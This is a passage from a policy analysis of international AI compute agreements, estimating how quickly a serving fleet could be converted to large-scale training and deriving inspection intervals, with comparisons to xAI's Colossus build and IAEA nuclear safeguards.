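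The method depends on the recording. When Kimpson left out a permitted activity, such as idling, the alarm went off almost continuously, and a verifier would soon have noticed the mistake. Training during the recording was more dangerous, because the software then treated training as normal and raised no alarm. Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recording, then run some known training to check that the alarm works, although this test doesn't expose every bad recording. Kimpson also used only one accelerator and one small model. A fleet that replaces its models every few weeks would need a new recording, with inspectors present, after each release.

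## Adding up the time and setting the inspection interval

Power measurements can't yet replace visits to a data hall, so a verifier has to decide how often inspectors should go. That depends on how long the conversion takes and how long the training run that follows has to last. No measured conversion is available, so the totals below add up estimates for the separate steps. They apply to the reference fleet, a crew of 100 and an owner who already trains large models elsewhere.

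### A schedule for each starting state

With a shared network, the owner stops the serving software and starts a training job. This takes hours if jobs of that size have run there before. If the largest earlier job used about 1,000 accelerators, the owner still has to double the job size five times, which takes 5 to 15 days.

In a throttled fleet whose network recently carried training, the owner may only have to change a setting and do a short trial run, which takes about a day. If the owner has to refit jumpers, check the links and run the trial, the work takes about a week. A network that has never carried a large job needs the full set of tests, which can last seven weeks.

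A fleet with no back-end network needs every step, and the total depends on how many of them the owner can run side by side:

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and cabling plan | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Power and cooling | Alongside | Alongside | 2 weeks |
| Switches, cards and fibre | 19 days | 27 days | 60 days |
| Link tests and burn-in | Alongside | Alongside | 4 weeks |
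| Trial run and scale-up | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| **Total** | **About 5 weeks** | **About 8 weeks** | **About 21 weeks** |
| After work in the hall begins | About 4 weeks | About 6 weeks | About 18 weeks |

The low and central columns assume that electricians prepare the switch racks while the crew adds network cards, and that engineers test each finished part of the network while the crew cables the next. The last doublings have to wait until the whole network is in place. The high column assumes no overlap. The fibre work determines how long the hall stage takes, and the scale-up determines how long the rest takes. With 300 workers instead of 100, the central total falls to between five and six weeks, and the scale-up then takes longer than the installation.

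All three columns assume that the parts are on hand by the time the plan is ready. Ordering them on ordinary commercial terms could add a year or more. An owner who has never trained at scale would need two to six months to get from a wired network to steady training, which raises the central total to between 15 and 32 weeks.

Preparation can greatly shorten the schedule, because the owner can finish the plan, the power work and the software long before anyone opens a server. If the owner also chooses the thinnest network, with one card for every eight accelerators, the crew needs about five days in the hall. A week of scaling up brings the total to 12 days.

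| Starting state | Low | Central | High | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared network | Hours | 1 to 2 days | 2 weeks | Scaling up |
| Throttled network | 1 day | 1 week | 7 weeks | Testing the links |
| No back-end network, thin and prepared | 12 days | – | – | Scaling up |
| No back-end network, full speed | 5 weeks | 8 weeks | 21 weeks | Fibre, or waiting for parts |
| Unsuitable chips | – | – | – | Getting new accelerators |

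The owner decides how much to prepare, so an assessor can't treat the low values as unlikely. For a fleet with no back-end network, 12 days is the safer figure until an inventory has ruled out a stock of parts and an inspection has found no empty, powered racks ready for switches. After that, it would be reasonable to plan on six weeks of visible work.

### Comparison with whole-site builds

Colossus 1 is the best check on these totals. Fortune (2024) reported Musk's claim that xAI had brought its 100,000 H100s online in 122 days "from start to finish". Lockwood, whose website documents large computing systems, cites Nvidia as saying that training started 19 days after the first rack arrived. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* adds that xAI moved into a dormant industrial building and then doubled the site to around 200,000 GPUs in roughly 92 more days.

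*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest frontier data centre build recorded by Epoch AI took around four months, about the same as the 122 days for Colossus. That build may well be Colossus itself, so the record does not independently confirm the 122-day figure.

The central estimate of eight weeks is less than half the time xAI took to build its site, which seems plausible for a fleet a third as large that already has its building, power, cooling and accelerators. xAI's doubling of its cluster gives a similar answer. It added 100,000 GPUs in 92 days, and at that rate 32,768 would take about 30 days, including the servers. The central schedule allows 27 days for the network alone. The high estimate of 21 weeks is longer than xAI needed for the whole site, so it describes an owner who is inexperienced, unlucky or in no hurry, and a verifier should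 not rely on it.

The 19 days are harder to use because they end at the start of training, which may have been on a small part of the cluster, whereas conversion time ends when a large run is steady. TechRadar's *xAI cluster is now the most powerful AI training system* quotes a warning from Tom's Hardware that nobody outside xAI knew how many of the GPUs were really online, because such clusters take time to debug and the company was still short of power.

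A conversion is harder than a new build in some respects, because crews have to open 4,096 working servers and run cables over them. xAI also built Colossus with Nvidia, which makes network cards and switches, so it probably didn't wait long for those. An owner with no transceivers in stock and no priority with suppliers could wait longer for them than xAI took to build the entire site.

If a fleet's chips are unsuitable for training, the owner has to bring in new accelerators, so the build times are the right comparison. The 19-day figure suggests that installation could be quick if a powered hall is ready, so the verifier has to rely on tracking the chips for warning.

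### How long the training run has to be

Lucid Computing describes a run that happens to fit the reference fleet. Its AI-generated appendix considers training on 40 trillion tokens with about 10²⁷ operations. That takes 69 million GPU-hours, or about three months on 440 pods of 72 GPUs. On the reference fleet's 32,768 accelerators:

69,000,000 ÷ 32,768 ≈ 2,100 hours ≈ 12.5 weeks

This assumes GB200s working at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed in an 8-bit format. Older chips would take far longer. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its 16,384 H100s processed about 2.6 million tokens a second. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, twice as many H100s would perform about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. They would need two and a half years to reach 10²⁷ operations, well beyond the 4.5 months after which a run is no longer worth continuing.

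But the relevant run size depends on the agreement. If the agreement forbids runs above 10²⁶ operations, the same H100s reach the limit in 13 weeks and the GB200s in nine days. An assessor should therefore divide the agreement's computation limit by the fleet's speed, then check whether the owner could combine several fleets. Four fleets like the one in Lucid Computing's example would finish the run in that example in about three weeks if they could work together efficiently.

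### The interval rule

Suppose that inspectors visit at regular intervals, and that the owner starts work in the hall the day after they leave. The next visit is the first chance to notice. The verifier then has to analyse the findings, and its government has to act before the run ends. So the longest safe interval follows from:

inspection interval + analysis + response ≤ conversion + run

Conversion here leaves out the planning on paper. Response covers everything from the verifier's report to the moment the run stops or stops mattering: consulting allies, confronting the owner, and imposing whatever penalty the agreement provides. Eight weeks is an assumption, and quick for a dispute between major powers. With one week of analysis and a 12-week run, a fleet that needs six weeks of visible work allows:

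6 + 12 − 1 − 8 = 9 weeks between inspections

A fleet with a shared network can convert almost at once, so its inspection interval is 12 − 1 − 8 = 3 weeks. The prepared owner with a thin network needs about two weeks to convert, which extends the interval to five weeks.

Visits alone can't reveal a conversion on a shared network, so inspectors there would need to read instruments that the owner can't alter, such as counters on the links between the pods, at least once every three weeks.

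Shorter runs soon exhaust the available time:

| Length of run | Near-instant conversion | 2-week conversion | 6-week conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 8 weeks | None | 1 week | 5 weeks |
| 4 weeks | None | None | 1 week |
| A few days | None | None | None |

"None" means that the owner could finish the training run before the response was complete, even if the verifier noticed the conversion on the first day. More inspections can't fix this. For any inspection interval to work, the conversion and the run together have to take longer than analysis and response, which total nine weeks in this example.

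Fine-tuning is in the bottom row because it can take days or less, and if everything it needs fits in one pod, the owner doesn't have to convert anything. The rule therefore can't protect an agreement that forbids fine-tuning. Such an agreement would have to control what runs inside each pod or who holds the finished models. Reinforcement learning poses a similar problem because it may need only a few thousand connected accelerators.

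Training runs also become shorter over time. If training methods keep improving threefold a year, a result that takes 12 weeks today will take about seven weeks in six months and four weeks in a year on the same fleet. With a six-week conversion, the inspection interval falls from nine weeks to about four and then to one. An agreement whose text fixes the number of visits would soon be out of date.

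The response is the easiest part to change because it takes no new hardware. If the two governments agreed in advance to shut off the hall's power within two weeks of confirming a conversion, analysis and response would take three weeks instead of nine. Readings could then be five weeks apart, even if the conversion were nearly instant and the training run took eight weeks. Governments will hesitate to commit to this, partly because a false alarm would shut down a service that customers pay for.

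### Missed signs and random visits

The rule assumes that inspectors recognise the conversion at the first visit after it starts. If the verifier wants to allow for one visit that misses it, two intervals have to fit into the same nine weeks, so inspectors should come every four and a half weeks.

Regular visits also let the owner know when the hall has to look normal. The alternative is to visit at random. Gan treats discoveries as random events with an average rate m, which makes the chance of at least one within a window w:

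1 − e^(−mw)

To have a 95 per cent chance of visiting within nine weeks, inspectors would have to come every three weeks on average, three times as often as under the fixed schedule. The extra visits make up for the long gaps that random timing sometimes produces. Setting a maximum gap and choosing the exact day at random within it would require fewer visits.

A chance of discovery much lower than 95 per cent might be enough to deter an owner. In Gan's worked example, a 32 per cent chance makes a secret advance no better than compliance, because an owner who is caught loses the benefits of the agreement and faces an open race. But at 32 per cent, an owner who cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. A government that regards a successful breakout as a disaster will want a 95 per cent chance of discovery.

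### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors set their intervals by similar reasoning. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert material from civilian plants to weapons. It defines "conversion time" as the time a state would need to turn diverted material into components of a nuclear explosive device. According to a passage reproduced in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time to detection "should correspond approximately to estimated conversion times".

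The agency turns this principle into timeliness goals, which set how often inspectors visit:

- One month for unirradiated direct-use material, such as separated plutonium, which needs little further processing.
- Three months for irradiated direct-use material, such as plutonium still inside spent fuel.
- One year for indirect-use material, such as natural uranium, which a state would first have to enrich or irradiate.

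The fleet's starting states closely resemble types of nuclear material. A fleet with a shared network is like separated plutonium, because almost no work remains. A fleet with no back-end network is more like spent fuel, because the valuable part is present but weeks of conspicuous work remain. A fleet with unsuitable chips is like natural uranium.

The assumptions behind the IAEA's goals are more useful here than the numbers. The agency assumes that the state already has every plant it needs, has tested the process with dummy components, and has built and tested the other parts of the weapon. According to its 2022 glossary, its standard inspection criteria are based on the premise that the ability to convert material cannot be ruled out for any state, whatever is known about that state. The equivalent for a serving fleet is to assume that the owner already has the switches in a warehouse,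 working software and a practised crew. The agency accepts longer detection times where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A verifier could likewise extend the inspection interval once it has fully accounted for an owner's spare parts and old training clusters.

The IAEA analogy fails in several ways, some of which help the verifier. The IAEA compares detection time with conversion time alone, so a discovery made exactly on time could come just as the weapon components are finished, leaving no time to respond. A converted fleet still has to complete a training run, which usually gives the verifier more time than the conversion does.

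Other differences make the work harder. Nuclear inspectors can weigh material and notice that some is missing. In a conversion, every accelerator stays in place, so inspectors have to notice that parts have been rearranged or are running a different job. The computation needed for a given AI model might also fall threefold every few years, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb doesn't. And an owner can copy a finished model to another country in hours, so shutting down the hall a day late won't undo the result.

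### Notice periods and a shrinking response window

An owner may also leave the agreement openly. Finke recommends four months' notice before withdrawal, based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre. If the fastest build takes about four months, members who give notice when construction starts are free to train again by the time the data centre is ready. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements Finke compares it with.

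Conversion weakens this argument. If the outsider already runs a large serving fleet, it could be training in eight weeks, or in hours with a shared network, while the members wait for their notice period to end. Finke acknowledges that the recommendation would change if data centres became quicker to build. A shorter notice period would let members respond to an outsider sooner, but it would give the remaining members less warning when one of them leaves. Four months, or about 17 weeks, is ample warning because it is nearly twice the nine weeks assumed above for analysis and response. An agreement that covers every state with a large serving fleet could keep the four-month period at less risk.

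Gan's model, published in November 2026, gives a reason to revise inspection intervals as an agreement ages. In its example, computing power doubles every six months, so the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months a year later. A verifier that promised at the start to detect any violation within a year could keep that promise in the second year and still detect a violation only after the follower had caught up.

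In the example, each month of delay in the leader's response shortens voluntary cooperation by about four months. Cooperation lasts until month 18.9 if the leader can restart at once, 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and 10.9 if it takes two. Rivals of similar strength have less time from the outset. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

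These numbers are illustrative, and Gan says that some of the values assigned to national survival and control are not based on evidence. The direction of the result is more robust than its dates.

The model leaves out conversion time. If the follower needed six weeks to convert its chips before starting a secret programme, cooperation would last until roughly month 25 instead of month 18.9, by interpolation between Gan's figures. This holds only if the leader can still restart immediately. If the leader's chips also need six weeks of conversion, the benefit disappears.

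### Slowing a conversion down

The same problem limits every measure that makes conversion slower. Suppose both sides remove equipment so that conversion takes ten weeks instead of six. If the response to cheating is a diplomatic or economic penalty, the inspection interval grows by four weeks. If the response is to resume training, the honest side also needs four more weeks to convert, and the interval stays the same. Slower conversion therefore works best when the penalties for cheating don't depend on the honest side's own accelerators.

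Where dismantling the network works, each week it adds to the conversion allows an extra week between inspections. Lengthening the interval from three weeks to nine cuts inspections from about 17 a year to six. That saving alone would hardly justify dismantling a network worth $150 million to $250 million. The better reason is that no inspection schedule can deal with an eight-week run on a shared network unless the operator first needs something like six weeks to convert it.

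| Measure | Time added to a conversion | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Removing network cards | About 8 days | Idle cards, and servers opened twice |
| Removing switches and fibre, and storing the switches off site | About 3 weeks, plus their return | Idle equipment, less efficient serving |
| Limiting spares | Weeks to months | Slower repairs |
| Sealed enclosures | Hours to days | An inspector at every repair |
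| Limits built into chips | Months or more, if the security holds | New chips, and difficult repairs |

Removing the network cards forces the owner to open every server again before training. It also leaves about $50 million of cards idle and can loosen cables inside the servers. Some operators would lose the fast links they use to serve mixture-of-experts models. Removal delays training only if the owner has no other cards, so this measure depends on separate limits on the owner's supply of cards.

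Storing switches off site has the same weakness, but if the verifier seals the warehouse or a third country holds the equipment, taking it back is a clear sign that doesn't depend on anyone noticing work in a crowded hall. Remounting the switches takes only about three days, so crews should also remove the fibre, which adds about 16 days of cabling to the rebuild. Stored switches lose value as faster models appear, and the owner may ask to replace them with newer ones that rebuild the network with fewer parts.

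Limits on spares could add the most time at the lowest cost. If each server in the reference fleet has one front-end link, those links use about 8,200 transceivers, one at each end. A 2 per cent reserve would be about 160, while the thinnest back-end network needs 24,576, about 150 times as many. A strict limit could make the owner wait for a large new order, and a verifier might notice the order. But the limit has to cover all of the owner's sites, and a company with training clusters abroad or a large cloud business will have legitimate reasons to hold tens of thousands of transceivers. A shortage of spares would also keep broken servers out of service for longer.

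Sealed enclosures shorten detection time by making the start of a conversion easier to establish, but they add little delay, since workers can cut them open. Lucid Computing suggests combining purpose-built server enclosures with cameras and spot inspections. At ordinary failure rates, technicians open three to seven of the reference fleet's servers a day for repairs, so inspectors would have to live near the site or accept many broken seals. Under the same proposal's traffic limits, each pod may only answer requests, so web searches, code execution and other tools have to run elsewhere. Lucid Computing calls this restriction the heaviest demand on developers and expects it to disrupt interactive debugging and custom research software in particular.

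Limits inside the chips would last longer than any of these. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues proposed a "fixed set", a pod whose chips exchange data at high speed only with one another. O'Gara and colleagues describe how security hardware in the pod could enforce this. It would hold the list of approved chips, test for changes to the firmware or connections, and disable the chips if it found any. New switches and cables would then be useless for joining pods, making the fleet less like those that need weeks of work to convert and more like those with unsuitable chips.

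This requires replacing or redesigning the hardware, so it can't help with most existing fleets. Repairs are another obstacle, because chips fail regularly and the pod has to accept replacements but reject unauthorised additions. O'Gara and colleagues list how to do this securely as an open question. They also warn that a few compromised devices might be enough to pass averaged gradients between pods, and that training methods that need little communication could work over the slow links that remain.

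A related design caps the number of chips that may connect, and only a trusted authority can raise the cap. This suits a company that may later receive permission to train. In an agreement between two states, the design's value depends on who can raise the cap. If the owner's government can, the whole fleet can be converted as soon as an official gives the order, and an assessor should classify it as throttled by a setting.

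Scher and Thiergart see the same trade-off in their own proposal for bandwidth limits with a physical switch. Easily reversed limits give signatories "an easy out", and a government may be more willing to accept a restriction that it can lift if training becomes safe or the agreement collapses. But such limits also make the agreement easy to break after a change of government or priorities. Their example is the US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. They think limits that have to last decades would need something more permanent than networking equipment.

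Storing the switches off-site is a possible compromise. A state that wants to leave the agreement can demand its switches back and will eventually get them, so it gives up nothing permanently. The demand also gives the other side advance warning, because the state still needs about six weeks to install and test the switches before it can begin a large training run.
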